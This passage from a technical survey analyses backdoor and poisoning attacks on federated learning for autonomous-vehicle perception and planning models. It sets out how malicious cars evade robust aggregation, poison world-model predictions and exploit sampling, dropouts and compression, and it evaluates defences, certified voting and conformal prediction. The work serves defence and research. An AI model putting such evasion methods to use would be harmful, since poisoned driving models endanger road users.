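where e is about 2.718 and k is the number of steps between the true class and the predicted one. Taking ice for dry road is five steps and counts about 4.6, while a mistake of one step counts about 1.4. If a model gets 90 of 100 images right and its ten mistakes are all one step, the score is 90/(90 + 13.6), or 87%. If they are all five steps, it falls to 66%.

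This is better than plain accuracy, but the weight is the same in both directions, so mistaking dry road for ice counts as much as mistaking ice for dry road. The score is also an average, so one total failure in 100,000 frames, even at the full weight of 4.6, would reduce it by less than 0.005 percentage points. A carmaker would need a separate result for each dangerous confusion, with enough test images for each.

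In *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, Mia and Amini (2025) trained a traffic-light classifier with 20 participants, five of them malicious, and tested 14 aggregation rules. One attack planted a backdoor and enlarged the malicious updates. Under this attack, accuracy fell to 51% with plain averaging but stayed above 96% with eleven of the other rules. The results include no separate figure for images with the backdoor's trigger, so a model with 99% accuracy could have either resisted the backdoor or learned it perfectly.

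### What current defences stop

Most tests that do measure backdoors separately use small photographs of everyday objects rather than roads. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test bench because earlier studies used settings too different to compare. In its main image test, ten of 100 participants were malicious, and the server selected ten participants at random each round. The attack began once the model was well trained and lasted 300 rounds. The table shows how often the trigger worked, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The A3FL and IBA attacks optimise the trigger instead of using a fixed pattern.

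| Aggregation rule | Fixed pattern | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Median | 59.5% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 31.9% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 60.5% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 64.5% | 60.8% |

The median and the trimmed mean did no better than the plain average here, because the malicious updates differed only slightly from honest ones. Krum did well against the fixed pattern, but it keeps only one participant's update per round. In Liu and Papadimitratos's road tests, it usually did worse than plain averaging, and one network trained with it recognised only 40% of water images. A carmaker could hardly accept such a loss of accuracy in exchange for protection against backdoors. Multi-Krum's result somewhat overstates its effectiveness, since the server knew how many malicious updates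 each round contained.

Attack success varied widely between rounds. Robust learning rate, which reverses the direction of changes that too few participants support, kept the fixed pattern's success rate to 11.3% on average, but in at least one round the trigger worked every time. The peak matters as well as the average because a manufacturer releases the model from a single round.

Some of IBA's success has little to do with collaborative training. Its triggers made the model misclassify up to 60% of test images before any malicious participant had sent a poisoned update. Rejecting bad updates cannot fix that weakness, because a model trained only by honest participants also has it.

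Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, tested seven defences against a stronger attacker, who sees all the honest updates and knows the aggregation rule. With 20 participants, one malicious participant was enough to defeat a limit on update size, brief retraining on clean data, and Krum. It took two to defeat median-of-means and four to defeat Multi-Metrics, which combines several measures of similarity.

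Fenaux and colleagues explain these failures by how far a malicious update lies from the honest ones. Filters catch distant updates but miss close ones. Brief retraining on clean data erases the weak backdoor left by close updates, but removing a strong one this way would damage the model. An attacker facing only one of these defences can therefore choose a distance at which it works poorly. Fenaux and colleagues propose combining the two, so that any update close enough to pass the filter leaves a backdoor weak enough for retraining to remove. They conjecture that some combination leaves no gap, but have not proved it.

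Three of their combinations remained "undefeated" with eight malicious participants out of 20, but an attack counted as a success only if the trigger worked at least half the time. Across their tests with this attacker, the trigger still worked in 12 to 38% of cases. Those rates may be tolerable for sorting photographs, but not for stop signs. The best combination on object photographs had a rate of 13.7%. At that rate, if an attacker put the trigger on ten signs and the outcomes were independent, a car passing all ten would have a 77% chance of missing at least one.

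This combination also reduced accuracy on ordinary images to about 75%, compared with 83% for an undefended model with one malicious participant. The method needs a small set of clean images on the server, here 2,000. A carmaker could collect these with its own test cars, but they would have to include rare conditions, because retraining might otherwise erase what the model had learned about them.

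### How many cars an attacker could control

These studies assume that attackers control between 5 and 40% of the participants, except for Zhang and colleagues' highway tests, where the share matters less because the damage is so obvious. Whether anyone could control that many is disputed. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) critically evaluates poisoning attacks on production systems, where this question matters most.

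The main reason to think such attacks unrealistic is the number of cars they require. Controlling 30 per cent of a fleet of 10,000 means controlling 3,000 cars. An attacker who had to buy or break into them one at a time would need a lot of money and time, and there are easier ways to cause a crash.

Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025) give some support to this view in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*. They simulated vehicles that learn from one another, without a server, to recognise malicious radio messages. An attacker planted a backdoor that made a malicious message pass as harmless if it contained a certain position. This trigger worked about 90% of the time when the attacker poisoned the data of 70 of the 94 participating vehicles, and just over 20% of the time with ten. On a vehicle that trained alone, it worked about 90% of the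 time after the attacker had poisoned a tenth of the vehicle's data, so collaboration helped considerably.

The opposing argument is that such results depend largely on the test set-up, and Dao and colleagues found problems with the evaluation of both attacks and defences. Some published attacks looked stronger than they were. The code for A3FL allowed pixel values that no real image could produce, and the attack became much weaker once they corrected this. Another attack worked well only if the server happened to select all the attackers together. Many researchers had tested their defences against only a few attacks, and some defences need clean data on the server. The need for clean data is a serious objection for private phones but a smaller one for a carmaker with test cars.

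A low share of attackers is reassuring mostly about overall accuracy, because honest participants constantly correct the model. If an attacker needs only one harmful behaviour, and honest cars have no images of the trigger, their updates may not correct it at all. Suppose that the server averages 100 updates per round, and that every malicious update aims all the way at the planted behaviour. Each one then closes 1% of the remaining distance. In a fleet of 5,000 cars, each car takes part about 20 times over 1,000 rounds. One malicious car would close 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%, of the distance, and five cars, or 0.1% of the fleet, would close 63%.

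This picture is much simplified. Honest training also changes the same weights and can erase a backdoor. In Dao and colleagues' test with the fixed pattern, after the attackers stopped, the trigger kept working more than half the time for 263 rounds under plain averaging, but for only six under the median. Still, a developer who relies on a low attacker share has to show that it is low enough to prevent a single planted behaviour, which a test of overall accuracy cannot do.

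Cars also differ from independent human attackers in that many run the same software. *FedTrident* assumes that some vehicles start out honest and later pick up malware. A flaw that lets malware into one car probably lets it into every car with that software version. The attacker then doesn't need to buy 3,000 cars, and reaching the last thousand may cost almost nothing.

An average attacker share is misleading when many cars run the same software. Suppose half the fleet runs the same version, and there is a 1% chance per year that somebody exploits a flaw in all of those cars. The expected share of malicious cars is 0.5%, which many aggregators could tolerate. But the actual share is either zero or 50%, and at 50% no aggregator can guarantee anything. The safety case has to address such an attack separately, either by showing that it is extremely unlikely or by limiting what it could do.

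A server could, for example, cap each software version at 20% of the updates in a round. This would help only if the versions shared few components, and the manufacturer would have to maintain at least five versions. Voting among separately trained models has the same problem if one flaw affects the cars that trained most of the models.

### FedWM-Guard and poisoned predictions

Newer driving systems may give attackers another target, the world model, which predicts how a traffic scene would develop if the car took various actions. A planner uses these predictions to choose an action. In *Poster: FedWM-Guard* (2026), Liu and Papadimitratos describe an attack they call imagination poisoning. The poisoned model predicts the next moment correctly but goes wrong several steps later, for instance by making an obstacle disappear. The planner relies on these longer predictions, but a test of short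 ones would not reveal the fault.

The proposed defence, FedWM-Guard, authenticates the vehicles and limits each one's influence. The server then tests every update on hidden scenarios and examines the futures the resulting model predicts. On the road, cars compare earlier predictions with what their sensors later observe and report persistent discrepancies, which the server can turn into new test scenarios. If the risk remains high, a separate controller that doesn't use the world model restricts what the planner may do.

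Looking at predicted futures is a sensible addition to measuring the size and direction of updates, but the hidden scenarios reveal a backdoor only if they contain its trigger. The comparison on the road can find triggers that nobody thought to test, though only after a car has encountered one. It also covers only the action the car took. If the model wrongly predicts that braking will cause a collision, the planner may never brake, and no observation will contradict the prediction. Liu and Papadimitratos list this limitation as an open question.

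The separate controller is probably the most valuable part for a safety case, because it can limit the damage even if every check on the updates has failed and the attacker controlled most of the fleet during training. But it needs its own way to detect obstacles, and the proposal assumes that the attacker has not taken direct control of the car's brakes or steering. Malware that can falsify a car's updates might also be able to take that control.

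The poster contains no experimental results. Liu and Papadimitratos plan to test the design in CARLA, a driving simulator, with different maps, weather and traffic for each simulated car. They intend to vary the share of malicious cars, give the attacker knowledge of the defence, and count collisions as well as prediction errors. They also plan to measure how many attacks the system detects when it wrongly rejects 1% or 5% of honest updates. With 100 honest cars in a round, a 5% rate would reject five, which may well be the ones that have driven where the others have not.

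## Certificates from voting among separately trained models

When all participants train one model, a backdoor that gets past the server's defence reaches every car. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by training many models. The server divides the participants into groups that don't overlap, each group trains its own model, and the finished models vote on every input. A malicious participant can ruin its own group's model but has no access to the others. The method certifies, for each input, how many malicious participants the answer can withstand, whereas error bounds for training limit the average damage to a model.

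### How the vote works

1. Each participant receives a permanent user ID when it registers. The server turns the ID into a group number with a hash function, which gives the same result every time but scatters participants as if at random. An attacker therefore can't move to another group later.
2. Each group runs federated learning by itself, with any aggregation rule. The server fixes the random choices in training beforehand, so the same honest members always produce the same model.
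3. All the models classify the input, and the label with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the label that comes first in a fixed list wins.

Suppose 50 models classify an object in front of a car, and 38 vote "pedestrian" and 12 vote "shadow". In the worst case, each malicious participant is in a different group and switches that group's model from "pedestrian" to "shadow", which cuts the 26-vote lead by two. Twelve malicious participants would still leave "pedestrian" ahead by 26 votes to 24, but a thirteenth would produce a tie. The answer therefore holds against any 12 malicious participants, or any 13 if "pedestrian" comes first in the list used to break ties.

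In general, if the winner has n_y votes and the runner-up n_z, the answer withstands

m = ⌊(n_y − n_z − t) / 2⌋

malicious participants. Here t is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it would not, and the brackets mean rounding down. Cao and colleagues prove that no larger number is possible without assumptions about how the groups train.

The formula starts from the votes of honestly trained models, but it also applies to votes that malicious participants may have influenced. If the models in a car vote 38 to 12 and at most 12 groups contain malicious participants, honest training would have led to the same answer. The car could therefore calculate a certificate for every image while driving, and slow down when the lead is small.

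The certificate also covers backdoors, because an image with a trigger is another input, and the honest groups' models never learned the trigger. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the certified results were similar with and without triggers. A trigger that also causes honestly trained models to misclassify images, like some of those in the backdoor tests on photographs, would still work.

The number of malicious participants covered by a certificate can't exceed half the number of groups, however large the fleet is. In a fleet of 10,000 cars, 12 malicious cars are only 0.12%. To withstand 1%, or 100 cars, the carmaker would need at least 200 groups. With 200, each group would average 50 cars, and all the models would have to agree.

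The proof limits the number of corrupted groups, and one group can contain many malicious cars. Suppose a carmaker has five software versions, each on 2,000 cars, and forms ten groups from each version. Malware that takes over one version corrupts ten groups, which is too few to overturn a vote of 38 to 12. Assigning cars to groups by hashing would spread the same 2,000 cars over all 50 groups, and the certificate would be worthless. Grouping by software version therefore seems better than grouping at random, if the versions don't share the flaw.

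### What the tests certified

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and whose certificates cover at least m malicious participants. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack by m malicious participants.

Cao and colleagues tested voting on handwritten digits, small photographs, motion data from 30 people's phones and posts by 80,000 Reddit users. With 1,000 participants in 500 groups and the digits spread evenly, they certified 81% accuracy against 100 malicious participants. When participants held different mixtures of digits, the best figure was 74%. A single model trained with plain averaging had a certified accuracy of zero against even one malicious participant.

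These groups had two participants on average, with about 120 images between them. That is enough to train a model to recognise digits fairly well, but far too little for road scenes.

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a single model rather than several. After each round, the server scales down the weights if their overall size exceeds a limit, then adds random noise to them. After the last round, it makes 1,000 copies of the model with different noise, and the copies vote. If an attack has moved the weights only slightly compared with the noise, the vote will have the same winner as it would have had without the attack.

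This certificate covers only backdoors up to a certain size, measured as the distance between an altered training example and the original. More noise allows a larger certified size but makes the model less accurate. Xie and colleagues tested the method on digits, letters and loan records, with 20 to 50 participants and usually one attacker, whose backdoor had a size of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is equivalent to changing one pixel by a tenth of the range. A white square of three by three pixels on a black background has a size of 3.

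The models in these tests had a single layer because the proof requires a bowl-shaped loss. The proof also assumes that the attackers all act in the same round and train honestly afterwards. According to Cao and colleagues, the method's certified accuracy is zero if even one participant can change its data without limit, as a car's owner could.

Voting has improved since then. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 100 participants images of only two of the ten digits. Random grouping can then produce a group with no images of a 7, so the certificates depend heavily on luck. In CARVY-FL, each participant first trains briefly and sends an update. The server uses these updates to estimate which participants have similar data, then spreads similar participants over different groups. The table shows how many malicious participants random grouping and CARVY-FL could withstand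 with 20 groups and 50 training images per participant.

| Certified accuracy stays above | Random grouping | Nakada and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 5 |
| 60% | 3 | 9 |
| 40% | 4 | 9 |
| 20% | 5 | 9 |

With 20 groups, no method of this kind can certify robustness against more than ten attackers, so nine is close to the maximum. Without an attack, the new method and random grouping were both about 90% accurate. Grouping similar participants together gave only 27% accuracy, because no model learned to tell all the digits apart. On small pictures of clothing, the new method again withstood about twice as many attackers as random grouping.

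This certificate has a gap, however. The proof holds only if each malicious participant affects just one group, but here the grouping depends on what the participants send. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may influence its own placement, and point out that the certificate covers every possible placement of the attackers. But a false first update could also change how the server sorts the honest participants, and so change the models of groups with no attacker in them. A carmaker could close the gap by grouping cars by records that participants cannot falsify, such as the country of sale.

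Other certificates count corrupted training examples instead of participants. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) accounts for how much false labels can affect each model, whereas simple vote counting treats a model as ruined by any false label. Splitting the training data into a few large groups can then give better guarantees than using many small ones, which would help with road scenes. So far, the exact calculation works only for very wide networks and false labels. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers simultaneous changes to the training data and the test image, with tests on digits and small photographs. Neither certificate transfers easily to a fleet, because one malicious car can falsify thousands of examples.

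### Stable answers can be wrong

If 45 of 50 models mistake a white lorry for sky, the wrong answer is still certified against 19 malicious participants. Certified accuracy excludes such cases, but calculating it requires the right answers, which a car on the road doesn't have. A large voting lead shows only that attackers probably didn't cause the answer.

Voting can also suppress rare experience, much as the median does. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 cars have driven on ice, and that hashing spreads the fleet over 50 groups. On average, about 33 groups will contain none of the 20. If the models from those groups mistake ice for wet road and the other 17 recognise it, the vote is 33 to 17 for "wet road", and this wrong answer is certified against at least seven malicious participants. A single model might also fail to learn about ice from so few cars, but it would at least be trained on the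 data from all 20.

Models trained on smaller groups learn less even about ordinary conditions. Nakada and colleagues varied the number of groups from 1 to 100 and added up the certified accuracies for different numbers of attackers. On digits, this total peaked at 853 with 20 groups and fell to 21 with 100 groups, where each model was trained on one participant's data, which covered only two digits.

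Voting need not increase the computation used for training, since each car trains in only one group, but each car must store and run all the models. Fifty copies of the network in the steering experiment take up only about 64 megabytes, while 50 copies of a network with ten million weights take up two gigabytes. Running 50 models also takes 50 times as much computation per image as running one. Cao and colleagues consider even 500 models practical, because developers can compress them and run them in parallel. That is plausible for a server, but less so for a car that must process several camera streams without delay. Training one small model to imitate the vote would avoid most of the computation, but the proof does not cover that model.

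### Steering angles, paths and objects

A vote needs a fixed list of possible answers, and a steering angle is a number. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, solve this by taking the median of the models' predictions and certifying that it stays within a chosen limit. If T models make a prediction, with T an odd number, and a of them are within the limit, the median stays within it after any

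R = a − ⌈T/2⌉

predictions change, where the brackets mean rounding up. For example, if 45 of 51 models steer at most five degrees to the left, then R = 45 − 26 = 19, so 19 malicious participants cannot push the median beyond five degrees. The limit to the right needs its own calculation, and the lower of the two numbers counts. In their tests, Hammoudeh and Lowd could guarantee up to half of the predictions when 1% of the training data were corrupt, and up to 30% of them at 4%.

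This certificate is closer to what a safety case needs than a limit on the error in the weights, because the developer can choose the range of angles that is safe at a given speed. But it covers only one image at a time, so an attacker who keeps the angle at the edge of the range in every image could gradually steer the car out of its lane.

For actions that consist of several numbers, *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the models' proposals. The paper proves that an attack can move this point only a limited distance if the number of malicious participants is less than half the number of groups. It tests the method on simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft.

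On a road, even a limited shift in a path can be unsafe, and a median path can be dangerous without any attack. Suppose that 25 models steer two metres to the left of a stationary lorry, 25 steer two metres to the right, and one drives straight at it. The median path hits the lorry. Voting on whole paths would avoid the collision, but left and right would tie at 25 votes each, and without a lead there would be no useful certificate.

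This scheme is harder to apply to object detection. A detector draws a box around each object it finds, and the models may find different numbers of objects. Before they can vote, a program must decide which of their boxes show the same pedestrian, and the voting proof does not cover that step. One workaround is to divide the road ahead into small squares and have the models vote on whether each is free. Every square would then have an ordinary certificate, but the planner would no longer have information about which squares belong to which object.

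### Prediction sets and their coverage

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels that contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 90%. To be cautious, a planner could brake whenever the set includes "pedestrian", even if "shadow" is more likely.

The method works with any finished model. A developer runs the model on calibration images, which were not used in training, and gives each image a score of one minus the probability the model assigned to the right label. With 999 calibration images and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 900th score in ascending order. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new image includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. For an image rated 55% pedestrian, 35% cyclist and 10% shadow, the set is "pedestrian or cyclist". If the new image comes from the same mixture of conditions as the calibration images, its score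 is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 900.

In the federated version, participants score their own images and send the server a summary. A malicious participant can pretend that the model is nearly always right, which lowers the threshold and makes the sets too small, or that it is nearly always wrong, which makes them too large to be useful. Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, simulated both attacks on five data sets, with 40% of participants malicious and a coverage target of 90%. Coverage fell to between 80 and 84% in the first attack, and in the second the sets contained every possible label.

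The Rob-FCP defence has each participant send a histogram of its scores. The server discards the histograms that lie farthest from their neighbours, much as Multi-Krum does. This restored coverage to about 90% under both attacks.

The theorem behind Rob-FCP guarantees much less than these tests suggest. One of the amounts it subtracts from the target coverage is

N_m · σ / (n_b · (1 − τ))

N_m is the total number of calibration images held by malicious participants, n_b is the number held by the honest participant with the fewest, and τ is the ratio of malicious to honest participants. The heterogeneity σ is the largest difference between two honest participants' expected histograms, on a scale from 0 to 2. If ten of 100 cars are malicious and all cars hold the same number of images, the formula gives 11.25σ. A σ of 0.08 means that two honest cars' histograms differ in the placement of 4%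 of their images, and this is enough to reduce the guaranteed coverage from 90% to zero. Collecting more images does not help if the malicious cars also collect more.

Rob-FCP also assumes that nobody attacked the training. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) addresses attacks on both training and calibration. In each training round, participants exchange only a random selection of the weights, so a malicious participant can add noise only to those. For models that predict a number, the prediction set is an interval. With 20 malicious participants out of 100, coverage stayed at 90% and the intervals were about 14% narrower than with Rob-FCP. The theory covers only linear models and attackers who add random noise. An attacker who sees which weights the server has selected and adapts to them could do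 more damage.

Perfect calibration doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the coverage guarantee holds for any model, including a poisoned one. The guarantee also doesn't apply to an image with the trigger, because such an image doesn't come from the same mixture of conditions as the calibration images. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) defines a stronger property for single images, under which attackers who poison both training and calibration data cannot remove a label from the set. Like a voting certificate, this property concerns stability, so a set that never included "pedestrian" can also have it.

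Like average accuracy, the stated coverage can hide failures in rare conditions. Unless the developer calibrates separately for ice, coverage could be 90% overall but zero on icy roads, and the car could not detect the failure from the set.

Even if coverage were 90% in every condition, the set would lack the right label in one image out of ten. Reducing this to one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration images, because with fewer, the method has to include every label. At ten images per second, even that lower rate would mean one miss about every 28 hours of driving. Many misses would be harmless, but regulators have suggested failure rates of around one in ten million hours.

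## Vehicles with limited and interrupted communication

Most theorems on Byzantine participants assume that every participant sends its whole update on time in every round. Cars can't do this because they lose their signal in tunnels, are switched off when parked, and share their radio link with more urgent messages. To work around these limits, developers can select only some of the cars for each round, let them train longer between messages, compress the updates, or have cars exchange models directly. Each of these measures changes how much harm a malicious car can do.

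### Object detectors on a simulated fleet

Cherukuri, Sha and Huang (2025), in *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, trained three versions of YOLO, a family of fast object detectors, and the slower Deformable DETR. Most of their tests simulated four cars with images from the KITTI or nuScenes datasets, or eight cars with images from BDD100K, which includes night, rain and snow. The scores below are mean average precision, which combines the share of objects a model finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. A box is correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover.

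| Training of YOLOv8 | KITTI | BDD100K | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images in one place | 81.6% | 61.4% | 56.3% |
| Federated averaging | 87.5% | 61.5% | 60.6% |
| Asynchronous federated learning | 82.0% | 45.7% | 41.8% |

Federated averaging's apparent advantage over central training rests on an uneven comparison, because the central model went through its images ten times, while each car went through its own 30 times (ten rounds of three passes). *FedPylot* (Quéméneur and Cherkaoui, 2024) gave both methods 150 passes with the YOLOv7 detector. Its best federated model scored 68.3% on KITTI, against 73.7% for central training. On a more varied collection with ten simulated cars, the scores were 47.8% and 52.9%. These scores are lower than those in the first comparison partly because *FedPylot* also required closer overlaps between predicted and actual boxes. Federated training therefore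 probably lowers accuracy by a few points even without attacks or lost connections.

Cherukuri and colleagues measured computing requirements on a data-centre processor. YOLOv8 needed 23 gigabytes of memory for images 640 pixels wide and 50 gigabytes for images 960 pixels wide, and the processor drew around 350 watts. Training on four images at a time instead of 32 cut the memory needed for the larger images to 8 gigabytes, but the score on BDD100K fell from 66.7% to 62.9%. Deformable DETR took more than 72 hours on BDD100K, so they dropped it from most of the tests.

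The study did not model bandwidth, delays or attacks, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of transmission times. YOLOv8 has 68 million parameters, or 273 megabytes at four bytes each. The study cites an estimate that a fast 5G link may deliver only 4 megabits per second to each vehicle. At that speed, the model would take nine minutes to download and another nine to upload. One round of training for the car with the most data took about a minute and a half on a data-centre processor. A car's own computer would be slower, but the radio link could easily be the bottleneck.

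A smaller model reduces the amount of data sent but is much less accurate. In FedPylot, a one-way transfer at two bytes per weight ranged from 12 megabytes for the smallest detector to 163 for the largest, and on the varied collection the smallest scored 33.3% and the largest 53.1%. Using fewer, longer rounds also reduced traffic, with almost no loss of accuracy. Ten rounds of 15 passes scored 47.3% with a third of the traffic of 30 rounds of five passes, which scored 47.5%. But all ten cars took part in every round, and none of them was malicious.

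### Drawing 20 cars from a large fleet

A server cannot wait for 10,000 cars in every round, so it draws a few at random. If 10% of a large fleet is malicious and the server draws 20 cars, the average draw contains two malicious ones. The chance of five or more is

1 − Σ C(20, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(20−k) ≈ 0.043

where the sum runs from k = 0 to 4 and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k cars out of 20. An aggregator built to tolerate four malicious cars therefore works outside its guarantee in about 43 of 1,000 rounds. One such round can be enough to ruin the model.

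The server could use a rule that tolerates nine malicious cars, since ten or more appear in only about seven rounds in a million. But κ, which limits how far malicious updates can move the result, can be no smaller than f/(n − 2f), where n is the number of cars in the round and f is the number of malicious cars the rule tolerates. Raising f to nine raises this minimum from 0.33 to 4.5, so the rule offers little protection in the ordinary rounds with two malicious cars.

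Larger draws ease this trade-off. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, proved that the number of malicious cars stays within the tolerated share a in all T rounds, with probability at least P, if the server draws at least

m = ln(T / (1 − P)) / D, with D = a ln(a/c) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − c))

cars per round. Here c is the malicious share of the fleet and a lies between c and one half. The table applies the formula to 1,000 rounds, a malicious share of 10% and a probability of 99%.

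| Cars drawn per round | Malicious cars on average | Malicious cars the rule must tolerate | Smallest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2.8 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 18 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 27 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 20 | 44 | 0.39 |
| 389 | 38.9 | 71 | 0.29 |

The first and last rows are thresholds from the paper. With 28 cars, a suitable rule certainly exists. With 389 or more, the guaranteed error is within a constant factor of the best achievable, so drawing more cars helps little. Neither threshold depends on fleet size.

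The formula is conservative. By direct calculation, 20 cars and a rule that tolerates nine would already meet the 99% target. Allouah and colleagues also trained a model on handwritten characters with 150 participants, 30 of them malicious. The formula gives a sample size of 57 participants per round, but training failed only when they drew fewer than 30.

These calculations assume that the server samples uniformly from the whole fleet, which it doesn't do if it picks from the cars currently online. If half of the honest cars are offline at any moment and the malicious cars are always online, the malicious share of the available cars is 18% instead of 10%. The chance that a sample of 20 cars includes five or more malicious ones then rises from 4.3% to 29%.

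### Several training steps between messages

When cars train for longer before they report, honest updates drift further apart. Suppose two honest cars train a single weight, starting from 0. The best weight for the first car's data is +1 and for the second's is −1, and each training step closes a tenth of the remaining distance. After one step the cars are at 0.1 and −0.1, and after ten they are at 0.65 and −0.65. Their average is still 0, but how far an attacker can move a robust aggregator grows with the spread of the honest updates, so the attacker can move it 6.5 times as far after ten steps as after one.

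It is therefore surprising that Allouah and colleagues found local steps to be helpful. In their theorem, the error that malicious participants cause, and that further rounds do not remove, is of the order

(tolerated share) · (σ²/K + ζ²)

where K is the number of local steps, σ² the random noise in a single gradient and ζ² the heterogeneity. If σ² is 10 and ζ² is 1, going from one step to ten reduces the bracket from 11 to 2, because a car that averages ten noisy gradients sends a more accurate update. The heterogeneity remains however many steps the cars take.

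The theorem requires the steps to shrink as their number grows. In the example, ten steps that each close a hundredth of the distance leave the cars at about 0.096 and −0.096, no farther apart than one large step would. When Allouah and colleagues went from 5 to 35 local steps and shrank the steps accordingly, accuracy under the stronger attacks improved. FedPylot's long rounds used full-sized steps to make more progress per message. The theorem does not cover such rounds, which save the most traffic.

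### Late and missing updates

When a car sends no update, the server cannot determine whether the car is in a tunnel or is withholding the update on purpose. If the server waits for every car, a single malicious car can stop the training by not replying. With 20 cars, of which four may be malicious, the server can count on only 16 replies. But the four missing cars may be honest ones with bad reception, so four of the 16 replies may be malicious, which raises the smallest possible κ from 0.33 to 0.5. In the table's row for 100 cars, where the rule must tolerate 27 malicious ones, the guarantee no longer holds if fewer than 55 cars reply.

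Cherukuri and colleagues tested dropouts in a fleet with no malicious cars. With all eight cars present, the three YOLO versions scored between 59.3 and 61.5% on BDD100K. When the two cars that together held three quarters of the data dropped out, the score was 47.8%. It is harder to explain why the score was 58.6% without the car that held half of the data, but only 52.8% without the third and fourth cars, which together held less than a fifth. They ran each test once, so some of this may be chance, and the figures are too uncertain for a carmaker to use in deciding how many dropouts a fleet can tolerate.

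The cars that drop out are also unlikely to be a random sample. A car on a mountain road in a snowstorm is more likely than most to lose its connection, and a fleet usually has too few images of such roads. Detection in snow was poor in the tests even without dropouts. YOLOv8 scored 63.6% on snowy images when trained only on snow, and 57.9% when trained on all kinds of weather. Darkness had a larger effect: a model trained on daytime images scored 62.5% on daytime images and 51.3% on nighttime ones. If cars driving in snow or at night in remote areas reply less often, the shared model will learn even less about those conditions, and the overall score will hardly show it.

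An honest update can look like an attack if it arrives late. A car that replies three rounds late has trained from an old version of the model, so its update may point away from the others. In asynchronous learning, the server avoids waiting by applying each update as it arrives. Cherukuri and colleagues attribute the poor scores of asynchronous learning to the fastest cars dominating the model, but they also stopped after ten updates. If each of these came from one car, the asynchronous model had received ten updates and the synchronous one 80, which would explain much of the gap in scores.

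In asynchronous learning, the server applies each update as it arrives, so a robust aggregator has no other updates to compare it with. A median, for example, would return that same update. An attacker can then influence the model just by replying quickly and often. The server can instead wait for updates from 20 different cars before combining them, but this brings back some of the delay that asynchronous learning avoids, and the first 20 cars to reply may include most of the malicious ones.

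### Compression and the room it gives an attacker

An update for a model with 25 million parameters takes up 100 megabytes at four bytes each. If a car sends only 1% of the values, chosen at random, 1 megabyte remains. Their positions add another 0.8 megabytes, unless the car draws them from a random seed that the server knows. The server multiplies the values it receives by 100, so that the compressed update Q(x) equals the true update x on average. The error in any single message is large:

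average of ‖Q(x) − x‖² = (d/k − 1) · ‖x‖²

With d = 25 million weights and k = 250,000 values sent, the factor is 99, so the error is typically ten times as long as the update.

Compression error can mask a malicious update. Even if all honest cars calculate the same update, their compressed versions differ widely because each car sends values for different weights. With κ = 0.5, the guarantee allows the combined result to differ from the honest average by about seven times the length of the true update, which is more than enough to reverse that update. If all cars sent values for the same weights, identical updates would stay identical after compression, but the server would learn nothing about the other 99% of the weights in that round.

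*Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, 2022) introduced a method called Byz-VR-MARINA. In most rounds, each car calculates how much its gradient has changed since the previous version of the model, using the same few images for both versions, and sends that change in compressed form. In a small share of rounds, say 1%, all cars send complete, uncompressed gradients to keep errors from accumulating. If a gradient has length 5 and changes by 0.1, compressing the change instead of the full gradient reduces the typical compression error from about 50 to about 1. As training settles, the changes shrink further and an attacker has less room to do harm. Each car sends about 2 megabytes per round on average, with half of the data sent in the rare uncompressed rounds.

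*Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0*, a revised version in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (2023), comes with a bound that separates the sources of disagreement. The average squared difference between two honest cars' gradient estimates is at most

8H + 8B‖∇f‖² + 8ζ²

where H is the average squared error of those estimates, ‖∇f‖ is the length of the average honest gradient, and B and ζ² describe heterogeneity. Better compression can only reduce H. The other two terms remain even if every car sends everything.

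With error feedback, the car compresses its update by sending only the largest 1% of the changes, and it adds the rest to the next update. If a weight should change by 0.01 each round and the car sends only changes of at least 0.05, it sends 0.05 every fifth round. Developers can combine this with momentum, a running average of gradients. If the average keeps 90% of its old value each round, the variance of independent noise falls to about a nineteenth, which makes an attacker's changes harder to hide.

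Both parts assume that the same car returns often. In a fleet of 10,000 with 20 cars per round, a car takes part about once in 500 rounds. By then the model has changed completely, so what the car left out last time is out of date. Allouah and colleagues make the same objection to reusing old gradients in federated learning. The server also cannot check a car's record of what it left out, so a malicious car can pass off a sudden large change as the accumulated remainder.

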